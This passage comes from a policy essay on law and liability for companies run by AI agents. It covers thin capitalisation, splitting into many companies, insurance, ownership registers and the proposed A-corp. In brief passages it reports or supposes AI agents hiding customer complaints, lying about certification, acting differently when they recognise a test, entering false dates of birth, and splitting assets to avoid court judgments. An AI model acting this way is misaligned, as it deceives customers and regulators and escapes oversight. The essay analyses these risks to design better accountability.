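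*How to Count AIs* argues that holding humans liable won't be enough once agents make countless decisions that nobody reviews. If the owner and the freelancer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still buried the complaints, neither was negligent, and penalizing either would do little to change how the agent behaves. This objection is serious for agents that work alone for months, but weaker for the charger shop, where the company is liable without fault and a human could have fixed the problem with one instruction.

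Objective standards also seem too mild for lying. Suppose the agent had told customers that a laboratory had certified the charger, while its written reasoning noted that no test had taken place. A human who did that would have committed fraud, and calling it carelessness would ignore the deception. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose letting courts weigh a set of factors and treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They say attribution "can operate without status" (quoted by the law firm Jones Walker), so the AI would not become a legal person.

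Mukherjee and Chang take a different approach, which they call operational agency. They would use an AI's design and records as evidence about the humans who built and deployed it:

- **Goals stand in for intent.** The court looks at what the humans set the agent to achieve. "Maximise profit" suggests recklessness or negligence at most, while "sell the remaining chargers before anyone finds out" suggests something much worse.
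- **Predictions stand in for foresight.** If the agent's log rated the charger as a fire risk, the people running it will find it difficult to say that nobody could have known.
- **Safeguards stand in for care.** The court considers whether the agent had a working way to stop sales or call a human, and how much one would have cost.

They then draw a graph of the humans, organisations and AI systems involved, with links showing who influenced what, to help a court divide the blame. The customer must still prove causation and damage separately.

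Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who trains a model on data about known risks can't later claim ignorance of them. This principle may be too broad. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes material about battery fires, nut allergies and people falling off ladders, so almost every accident would count as foreseeable and the test would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones. They leave courts to decide how far the principle should go. Logged warnings are much better evidence of foresight because they concern the particular charger. Companies might respond by logging less, although they have had the same temptation with internal memos for decades.

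### What criminal law can do to a company without staff

Most serious crimes require a guilty act and a guilty mind. A company has no mind, so American courts attribute its employees' state of mind to it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1909, prosecutors have been able to convict a company for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. A federal appeals court went further in 1987 and allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the basic doctrine still requires a culpable human, and a company run by agents may not have one.

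This differs from how other legal persons work. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

Prosecutors can struggle to hold a company criminally liable even when it has plenty of staff. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charger shop has no human in a comparable role.

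A prosecutor could still charge the shop with a regulatory offence that requires no guilty mind, such as some safety offences. The court could fine the shop, but the shop has only $3,000, and a court cannot imprison a company. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre think the lack of a prison threat would weaken deterrence. They also expect evidence of intent to be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. That volume would be a difficulty in a complicated fraud, but the shop's three complaints and three refunds are easy enough to read.

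*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes preventing such harm by designing agents to obey the law. An agent that refused to sell a charger it had reason to think dangerous would protect the customer better than a prosecution after the charger had caused harm.

Criminal law works best against a human who used the agent deliberately. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who commits a crime through a go-between with no guilty mind is as guilty as if they had committed it directly. An owner who knew about the fires and told the agent to keep selling could go to prison. Courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as having known it, so an owner who suspected a problem and avoided reading the inbox would risk conviction too. But if the owner and the freelancer trusted the agent and never thought about the chargers, prosecutors probably couldn't convict anyone of a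 crime that requires intent.

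## Limited liability when one operator can own thousands of companies

The customer whose kitchen burnt down can win a lawsuit against the charger shop and still collect only $3,000, because that is all the shop has. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might order. Many small businesses are judgment-proof without intending to be, but an operator who can form companies for almost nothing can choose to keep few assets in each one.

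### Why a company with little to lose takes more risks

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how a lack of assets affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. They may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good, and be careless about it. They also have little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for the $70,000 they could never have paid themselves.

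The charger shop shows how limited liability affects care. The three complaints suggested a one in 50 chance of a fire, which was enough to justify giving up $1,500 in sales. But the shop could lose at most $3,000, so its expected loss from a fire was only $60. An agent that was instructed to maximise the shop's money and calculated correctly would keep selling.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A risk-neutral company whose assets y are less than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, so the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

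The negligence rule reduces this problem somewhat. Under that rule, taking proper care removes a company's liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely. Shavell shows that some companies will therefore take proper care even though they couldn't pay for the full harm. The charger shop is too poor for this to work, because it would spend $1,500 to avoid an expected loss of $60.

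### What an operator saves by splitting

An operator who splits a business into n companies needs the first one anyway, so the added cost is the price of the other n − 1. Splitting pays when:

cost of each extra company < (expected payouts by one company − expected payouts by n companies) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose an operator's agents do 1,000 independent jobs a year. Each job has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $500,000 of harm, and the operator has $1,000 of assets for each job.

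A single company that does all the jobs has $1 million. It has a 36.8 percent chance of exactly one accident in the year, which would cost it $500,000, and a 26.4 percent chance of two or more, which would cost it the full $1 million. Its expected payout is about $448,000, close to the expected harm of $500,000.

If 1,000 companies do one job each, each company has a 0.1 percent chance of losing its $1,000, so their expected total payout is $1,000. Splitting the work this way saves the operator about $447,000, so it pays if each of the 999 extra companies costs less than about $447.

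Ordinary fees are close to the level at which the split stops being profitable. Delaware charges $510 for an LLC in the first year, which is slightly too much for the split to be worthwhile, but Wyoming's fees are low enough. At a tenth of a penny each, the 999 extra companies would cost about a dollar. An operator can already split a business almost as cheaply with Delaware's unfiled series, if the liability shields between them hold.

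However, the operator doesn't have to choose between one company and 1,000. Smaller splits are much better value at today's prices:

| Number of companies | Assets of each | Expected payouts in a year | Payouts plus $510 for each extra company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $448,000 | $448,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
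| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $510,000 |

At Delaware's prices, splitting into forty companies cuts the operator's expected bill by about 90 percent. Present fees therefore prevent only the most extreme splitting. If formation became almost free, the operator would move from forty companies to 1,000, and the most a victim could collect would fall from $25,000 to $1,000. But the victim already loses most of the $500,000 at present fees.

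The example assumes that accidents are independent, which may be wrong if the same model does every job. If instead the jobs either all went wrong or all went well, a single company would have a 0.1 percent chance of losing its $1 million. It would expect to pay $1,000, the same as the 1,000 companies combined. Splitting would save nothing, because even the single company could cover only $1 million of the $500 million of harm. Real agents would presumably fall between these extremes.

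### New York's taxi companies

Taxi owners in New York were dividing their fleets among small companies long before formation was cheap. In 1937, 380 companies owned the city's 8,424 fleet taxis. By 1958, 2,120 companies owned 6,816 of them, according to *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. The average fell from about 22 taxis per company to about three.

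The Ackerman family had split 300 taxis among 150 companies with identical officers. After one of the taxis knocked down a pedestrian and fractured her pelvis, the agency that handled the family's claims offered $3,500. It explained that the company that owned the taxi had a $5,000 bond and two taxis worth $2,300 each. Each taxi also had a city licence with a market value of about $17,000, but accident victims could not legally seize it.

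Judge Saul Street accepted that lower tax rates for small companies explained some of the splitting, but thought most owners mainly wanted to avoid paying victims. Owners could have quadrupled a fleet taxi's insurance cover by raising the premium from $110 to $165 a month. The extra $55 was little more than a taxi took in a day.

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered a similar fleet in *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966). John Walkovszky said that a taxi had run him down and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two taxis and apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance per taxi that the law required. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally.

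The court dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky amend his complaint. The majority reasoned that people may form a company specifically to avoid personal liability. In its view, a driver who owned a company with one taxi and the minimum insurance was not committing fraud, so neither was someone who owned ten such companies. If the minimum was too low to protect the public, the majority held, it was up to the legislature to raise it. In dissent, Judge Keating argued that the owners had deliberately underfunded the companies and drained their income. He thought the legislature had set a low minimum for people who could not afford more insurance, and had not meant to protect owners who could.

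Keating's account of what the owners were doing is persuasive, but the majority had a good reason for caution. If thin funding alone made Carlton liable, thousands of drivers who each owned a single taxi would be liable too. A court dealing with agent-run companies would have the same difficulty writing a rule that holds an operator with 1,000 shops liable but not the owner of one.

The New York taxi fleets are the closest precedent for the worked example, and they are consistent with the table. Owners split their fleets into companies with two taxis each, despite paying ordinary formation costs.

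### Evidence from hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for similar behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after workers are exposed, which gives a company time to disappear before anyone sues. Large firms could avoid these claims by leaving the dangerous stages of production to small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins ran regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors.

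*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a company that was fined far more than it was worth. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both firms illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, when the company was worth $32.

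Alberini and Austin also studied toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995, as more states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule, and after accounting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious. Their results also suggested that firms were moving risky work to smaller companies. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. The evidence that liability rules lead to new companies is therefore weaker than the evidence that they affect which companies do the dangerous work.

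*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides better evidence that limited liability itself changes behaviour. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts already applied a similarly narrow rule, so Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

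Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment barely changed, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts.

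An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, but these plants had inspectors, long-term staff and often a well-known parent. A disposable online company can operate without any of these, so the effect could be larger. The study also covers only companies that already existed, so it can't show how many more an operator would create if incorporation were free.

*New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024) reports that Lee and Bansal analysed 7,400 US businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. They found that the most polluting sites were overwhelmingly many layers below the parent company. Corporate groups do seem to place their most polluting work in distant subsidiaries, but this pattern could have innocent causes, such as a group buying an old factory together with the company that owned it.

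### Minimum capital and bonds

A government could require every company to start with a minimum amount of money. American states once did this, but the amounts were too small to compensate the victims of a serious accident. According to Shavell, Kentucky required $1,000 before it abolished its rule. The same requirement would change nothing in the worked example, where each company already has $1,000.

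A bond is stronger because a third party holds the money for victims and the owner can't take it out. If each company must post $10,000 and tying up that money costs 5 percent a year, each bond costs the operator $500 a year. The 1,000 companies would expect to pay victims $11,000 in total, which reduces the saving from splitting to about $438 for each extra company. That is less than the $500 cost of a bond, so forming all 1,000 would lose money even if formation were free.

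This success is limited. If the operator formed the companies anyway, a victim with a $500,000 loss would collect only $11,000. Splitting into 40 companies would also still be very profitable, since the 39 extra bonds would cost $19,500 a year and cut expected payouts from about $449,000 to about $35,000. The result also depends on the interest rate. If the bonded money earned 3 percent, each bond would cost a net $200 a year, and even 1,000 companies would be cheaper than one.

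A bond of $500,000 would protect the victim of any single accident but would also exclude many honest businesses. Shavell objects that asset requirements shut out people who could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst harm they might cause. In the example, somebody would have to tie up $500,000 to do a single job with an expected loss of $500.

Pearson discusses a further difficulty with bonds for AI agents in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. A financial penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if whatever made the decision loses something when the company pays. Pearson therefore wants to tie the agent to the company so that abandoning it would mean a substantial loss for the agent. *How to Count AIs* relies on the same condition in its case for A-corps. It assumes that AI managers will be careful because damages would use up resources they need for their goals.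 That is plausible for a company that builds up money and computing power over several years, but much less so if the owner removes the takings every evening or the agent has 999 other companies.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance deals with splitting more directly, because the premium depends on the risk, not the number of companies. In the example, a fair premium for full cover is $500 a job. The operator would pay $500,000 a year whether it ran one company or 1,000, and every victim would receive full compensation.

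Whether insurance also makes companies more careful depends on what the insurer can see. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly, the best insurance rule is better than the best minimum-asset rule. If they can't, insurance may make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium leaves the company with less of its own money to lose.

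Insurers might find agents easier to assess than human managers. An insurer could read an agent's instructions, require it to pass safety complaints to a human, and check its logs. But a model that recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Andon Labs' vending simulation, might behave differently when an insurer tests it than when it runs a real business.

Some encouraging evidence comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that their own assets could not cover. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that the rule substantially improved small firms' environmental records and reduced their production. Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably while those of large drillers did not, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The small drillers with the worst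 records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

This is the best real-world support for any of the remedies considered here, but an insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for online shops. A regulator can find an oil well, and the well can't move to another state. An agent could sell chargers through a company registered somewhere that doesn't require insurance, unless the places where its customers live also enforced the requirement, perhaps through marketplaces and payment firms.

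Owners can also get rid of a company before its largest bills arrive. Plugging an old oil well costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenues, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. Any insurance required of agent-run companies would have to keep covering their past work after they were sold or closed.

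The amount of cover required also has to keep up with the harm. New York set its $5,000 minimum for taxis in 1932 and had not raised it by 1958. Shavell argues that requiring insurance tends to do more harm than good when a firm endangers only its own customers, because they can take the danger into account when deciding what to pay. That depends on what the customers know, and somebody buying a charger can't easily tell that the shop has only $3,000. The argument also doesn't cover a neighbour who never bought anything from the shop but whose house burns down too.

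### Treating sister companies as one enterprise

Courts could instead ignore the divisions between companies that operate as one business. In the worked example, victims could then collect from the whole $1 million again, and expected payouts would return to about $448,000. Owners of a single company would be unaffected, which avoids the majority's worry in *Walkovszky*.

The New York Court of Appeals accepted the principle in that case. It distinguished between a company that is part of a larger business and one that is a front for a person's own affairs. If the ten taxi companies were really one business, they could be liable for each other's debts, but this would not make Carlton personally liable. The court cited an earlier case in which an affiliated company was held liable because it had put its name on four companies' taxis and had serviced, repaired and dispatched them.

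Similar evidence would often exist for agent-run companies, such as a shared set of instructions, one supplier account and a single person paying for the model. Groups of companies with different businesses would be harder cases. An owner who keeps a kettle shop and a translation service in separate companies has a reasonable argument for keeping their debts apart. Meow recommends separate LLCs partly to contain lawsuits, but it advises against them for agents that share a product and have no separate finances, which it describes as arguably one agent running on several threads. Courts could reasonably adopt that distinction, which would count against an operator who split 1,000 identical jobs among 1,000 companies.

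But combining the companies lets a victim recover only the money still in them. If the operator leaves $1 in each of 1,000 companies, the group has only $1,000. According to Keating, some of the taxi owners had similarly kept their companies' income out of reach. To recover more, the victim would have to prove that the operator had improperly taken the money out, or sue the operator personally.

### Making the owner pay

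The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay any tort damages their company can't. A shareholder with 1 percent of the shares would owe 1 percent of the shortfall. Banks and suppliers, who can protect themselves in advance, would still have no claim on the shareholders.

Under this rule, the operator in the example would gain nothing by splitting, since a sole owner would owe every company's whole shortfall. The rule also fits Shavell's condition for holding someone liable for harm that another party causes, which is that the person held liable has assets and can control what the injurer does. An operator who writes the instructions for 1,000 agents can influence what they do.

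The usual defence of limited liability is about investors in a very different position from an operator who owns thousands of companies. In Akey and Appel's summary of the main arguments, limited liability reduces shareholders' need to monitor a company and encourages them to spread their money across many. Without it, somebody with a few shares in each of 200 companies might have to watch the managers of all 200, since any one company's liabilities could cost the investor a house. Proportional liability would weaken this argument but not remove it.

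Hardly any of the usual case for limited liability applies to disposable companies, which have one owner, no outside investors and no market for their shares. Akey and Appel note Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that, even in ordinary corporate groups, many of the benefits of limited liability do not extend to a parent company. A parent already has to monitor its subsidiary, and it doesn't hold the subsidiary's shares to diversify a portfolio.

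Meow gives two other reasons for each agent to have its own company. The agent's earnings are easier to see, and a hijacked agent can empty only its own company's account. These are sensible precautions, but an operator could get most of that protection from separate bank accounts and spending limits within one company. Limited liability adds protection from creditors and victims.

The best argument for keeping limited liability is that it helps people try new things. Somebody with a house and an idea for a kettle shop might never start if they could lose the house over one faulty kettle. Insurance would help, but an insurer might refuse to cover a new kind of business or charge too much. A legislature could keep limited liability for a person's first few companies and make the owner liable for the torts of any others, or it could keep limited liability for any company with adequate insurance.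 The numerical limit would give operators a reason to register companies in other people's names, so the insurance condition seems better.

Unlimited liability also compensates victims only if the owner has money. An operator could make a thinly funded parent company the sole shareholder of all 1,000 companies, or pay somebody with no savings to hold the shares. The victim would then have a valid claim for $500,000 against an owner who could not pay it either, and would have to show who was really in control.

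## Finding out who is behind a company

A victim who wants to recover money from the operator personally has to find the operator first, and American public records are little help. *How to Count AIs* notes that neither Delaware nor Wyoming requires an LLC to name its owners in its formation documents. A victim who served papers on the charger shop's registered agent would not learn from this who owns the shop, or whether the same person owns 999 others.

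### What registers record

Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The Treasury has since undone most of it. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies created in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information US persons had reported. Butler Snow (2026), a law firm, cautions that the Act may apply to American companies again. The statute is still in force, so a later administration could write a stricter rule, but it would have to collect the information again.

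A company formed abroad that registers to do business in a US state must still generally report its foreign owners, but the same owners could form a Delaware LLC without reporting anyone. An overseas operator who wanted a thousand companies would therefore disclose less by forming them in Delaware than by forming them abroad and registering them in a US state.

The UK has moved in the opposite direction. It has published the names of company owners for years, but at first nobody checked the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) cites a Mr Jesus Christ on the register, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Since November 2025, the people who run and control British companies have had to verify their identity. This should stop most invented names, and an AI agent can't honestly complete the check alone.

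Identity verification shows that a person exists, but not that they control the company. Someone with a genuine passport can hold shares on another person's behalf, even in a thousand companies. But the register would then show the same name a thousand times, which should at least give an investigator a reason to look further.

### What banks check

For most American companies, the main check on who is behind them comes when they open a bank account. A careful bank looks the company up in the state register, works out who manages it and contacts those people to confirm their authority, sometimes with notarised documents or a meeting. A 2016 federal rule also required banks to identify and verify the beneficial owners of a corporation or LLC every time it opened an account (Mintz, 2026). FinCEN relaxed this rule in February 2026, and banks must still check the owners when a company first becomes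 a customer but no longer have to repeat the check every time it opens another account (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

The change should make little difference to an operator with a thousand LLCs. Each LLC is a separate legal person and therefore a new customer, so its first account should trigger a check.

Banks are now the closest thing the United States has to a register of owners, but the information is scattered among them. If an operator spread a thousand companies evenly across fifty banks, each bank would see only twenty. A victim would usually need a court's help to get any of this information.

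### Shopping for an anonymous company

Prosecutions are a poor guide to whether identity checks work, because the owners who hide best never appear in court. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the checks on shell companies by posing as customers. Shell companies have a legal identity and little else. Most are lawful, but they are useful to criminals if nobody can trace the owner. A blog post about the project, also titled *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014), cites a review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, less often, trusts.

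The researchers searched the web for firms that form and sell companies, and found 3,773 in 182 countries. Nearly half the firms were American. The researchers then invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names. Each email gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as limited liability, lower taxes and privacy, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

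The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email. Some consultants seemed harmless. Others came from countries known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a profile that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identifying owners, and in others the consultant offered to pay extra to avoid them. Because the researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, they could attribute differences in the replies to what the emails said.

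In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Customers who looked corrupt received fewer replies, but the firms that answered them were less likely than usual to demand certified documents. One firm offered an anonymous company to a customer with a terrorist-financing profile "for an extra $25". Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering firms more money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

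Findley and colleagues summarise these results with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. The count was more than 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms usually ignored the emails, probably because many serve only domestic customers. But of the 660 American replies, 274 offered a company without asking for identification.

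Pressure from larger countries, which demanded stricter rules offshore than they enforced at home, probably explains much of tax havens' better record. Several countries that regulate company-formation firms had near-perfect records in the experiment, so checks can work when somebody enforces them. The United States did not license these firms.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The worldwide Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10, so anonymous companies had become slightly easier to find. Firms asked for certified documents in 5.6 percent of approaches, down from 9.7 percent. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so this is only weak evidence that compliance declined, but a decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement.

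Banks did little better at telling risky customers from safe ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. The project's published data cover a dozen companies, 5,000 banks and more than 15,000 emails. Banks treated companies linked to corruption, terrorism or tax evasion only slightly differently from innocuous ones. However, some banks that replied favourably might have refused to open an account later.

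An agent would make it much easier to find a firm that asks for no documents. Sharman and the other researchers needed a team of assistants to send their emails, but an agent could write to every firm on the list in an afternoon and pick out those that asked for no documents. Because the agent needs only one such firm, the checks would not be much of an obstacle unless nearly all of a country's firms complied.

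### Why agents are hard to identify

Even if a register of owners linked every company to a human, investigators would still have to work out which company or person sent the agent that caused the harm, and agents make this unusually difficult.

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate the difficulty with an example. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow connection, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network. After the FBI visits, the householder asks Claude to investigate. Seventeen copies of Claude had worked with a GPT model and several small Qwen agents, which had consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost. An agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude approved the route, but nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

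Unlike a human suspect, who has one body and usually one name, an agent can copy itself in moments, combine with other companies' agents on a single task, and disappear when the task is done. Its model, instructions and memory can each change until little of the original is left. It can also give a false name, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. In one version of the example, a criminal has tricked a GPT model into building a network of hijacked devices, and a trap catches the householder's innocent Claude.

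### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib divide this difficulty into two problems. One is thin identity, which means tying an AI's act to a human. In the home-network example, a court would have to know who was running the unclaimed Claude before it could consider whether that person was careless. This kind of problem is familiar, since banks already have to tie payments to people.

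Thick identity means being able to tell apart AI actors that each have stable goals. It would allow the law to put pressure on the AI itself by taking away its money or permissions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want this for cases where even a careful human could not have prevented the harm. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Making Walmart pay may be useful, but a legal system that could punish only Walmart would ignore the employee, who could most easily have prevented the deaths.

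Punishing an AI will not deter it unless the penalty falls on the right actor. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain this with twins called Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the first pair as two actors and the second pair as one.

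Claude's seventeen copies are likewise one actor if their goal is a faster network, no matter which of them achieves it, but seventeen if each copy's goal is to be the one that achieves it. Counting models, copies or conversations could therefore give the wrong number of actors, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings.

This approach works only if AIs change their behaviour when costs change. That seems a reasonable assumption about agents in general, since much of their usefulness comes from finding another way when one becomes too expensive. It is less certain that they will correctly weigh the risk of a distant lawsuit, given that Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, lost track of its own attendance policy for months.

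### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, is meant to solve both problems. AIs would run it and disclosed humans would own it. The scheme relies on digital signatures. A private key is a secret code that its holder uses to sign a message, and a matching public key lets anyone else check the signature. In the charger shop, it would work like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and discloses their ownership. The registry gives the A-corp a unique number, and a sale of the business takes effect only when the registry records it.
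2. The owner gives the master key to an AI manager. Whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents. One agent may read customers' messages but not spend anything. Another may buy stock for up to $100 at a time. The manager can set an expiry date or cancel a token.
4. The buying agent presents its token to a supplier. The supplier's software checks the signature against the public registry and confirms that the order is within the agent's limit. An order for $5,000 fails, much as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.
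5. The signature stays on record. If the chargers catch fire, investigators can trace the order from the token to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

An act done with valid credentials counts as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not disown an order by claiming that a sub-agent had gone beyond its job. A court would not have to decide whether the agent that placed the order is the same one that later dealt with it.

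The technology is already in wide use. Web browsers check signatures in a similar way to confirm that they have reached the right site, and office software gives different employees different permissions. The public registry and the duty to use it would be new. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't expect people to adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer has a reason to avoid checking. The three scholars would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

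This design is good for tracing an act to a company, but less secure at the last step, from the company to a human. A signature proves that somebody used a key, but not who used it. If a thief copies the shop's master key, the shop appears to have authorised whatever the thief does. A company could also name a paid stand-in as its owner, which would defeat the A-corp's registry as easily as it defeats an ordinary one, unless officials investigated. To adopt the design, the United States would have to reverse its recent decision to stop asking domestic companies who owns them.

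Another gap is that the scheme would not require people to show new identification when they act for themselves, so an agent using its owner's accounts could pose as the owner and avoid the registry. This is a realistic possibility, since Gemini 4 Neon twice typed a made-up date of birth into a form during Andon Labs' trial of fifteen businesses.

### Why each A-corp is supposed to behave as one actor

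The argument for thick identity is more ambitious, because nobody would have to examine an AI's goals or decide how many AIs there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal. Above all it needs computing power, without which it can't run. If A-corps hold those resources, an AI manager will be careful about whom it trusts with them.

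Suppose one copy of Claude holds an A-corp's master key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy shares the master key, the second may spend the money on the flight to Copenhagen, and the first has no legal remedy. The first will therefore offer a token with narrower permissions, perhaps one that only lets the second compare the prices of taxis to the airport. It may grant wider permissions later if their goals turn out to be compatible. The second copy has a reason to accept because it has no money of its own.

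Some managers will trust the wrong agents anyway. Their A-corps will waste money on internal fights, run out of computing power and close. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be those whose most powerful agents share the same goals. Such an A-corp would behave as one actor and try to avoid lawsuits, because paying damages would leave it with fewer resources for its goals.

This is roughly how a human company works. Founders choose partners carefully and give a new stock clerk a key to the storeroom but not access to the bank account. The argument explains fairly convincingly why an A-corp's managers would come to agree with each other. It gives much less reason to believe that the actor running one A-corp is not also running a thousand others, which courts and regulators also need to know.

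### What happens if A-corps cost nothing

*How to Count AIs* addresses this worry in a footnote. It argues that a separate A-corp for every copy of an AI is unlikely, because each one would cost something to register and fund, and having too many would get in the way of running the business. It gives the example of AT&T, which has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

The first reason depends on a registration cost that might disappear. If registering costs a fraction of a penny, the cost deters nobody. Automation doesn't make it cheaper to raise money for an A-corp, but an A-corp has to hold a meaningful amount only if the law or its customers require it, and the proposal sets no minimum.

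Splitting assets among A-corps would then protect an AI manager just as it protects a human operator. With $100,000 in one A-corp, a manager that cares about resources would refuse a shortcut that earns $500 but carries a one in ten chance of a $50,000 court judgment. If the money were divided equally among 1,000 A-corps, the same manager would take the shortcut, because a judgment could reach only the $100 in one of them.

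Like the second pair of twins, these A-corps have separate legal names but a common goal, so punishing one achieves little while the rest carry on. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib themselves warn that treating a unified agent as several invites evasion. Selection wouldn't correct this either, because a judgment might close the A-corp that took the shortcut, but the manager would survive and could replace it for less than a penny.

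Much therefore depends on the second reason, that too many companies would get in each other's way. This is true of AT&T, because millions of subsidiaries would need contracts with each other, separate accounts and people to manage them. But an AI manager could automate most of that work. The A-corp design would make it easier still, because one A-corp can issue tokens to another. A manager could use one A-corp to direct the other 999, much as it directs sub-agents within a single company.

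Human businesses have also split up when doing so was profitable. New York's two-taxi companies could still share a garage and a dispatcher. AT&T may have kept its customers together only because it had little to gain from separating them.

Splitting a business into several companies would have drawbacks even if formation were free. A new company has no reputation, and one with $100 can't get much credit or sign a long lease. Customers making large purchases may insist on an established company that could pay damages. An agent that wants to run a warehouse for ten years therefore has good reasons to keep one well-funded A-corp.

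The resource argument is weakest for disposable companies, such as one that an agent uses to send a single batch of false invoices. It is also weak when the likely victims are strangers, since they never choose whom to deal with. It is strongest for businesses that would probably have behaved tolerably anyway. This weakness would matter even if every A-corp stayed small, so it is separate from critics' worry that A-corps would give AIs too much power.

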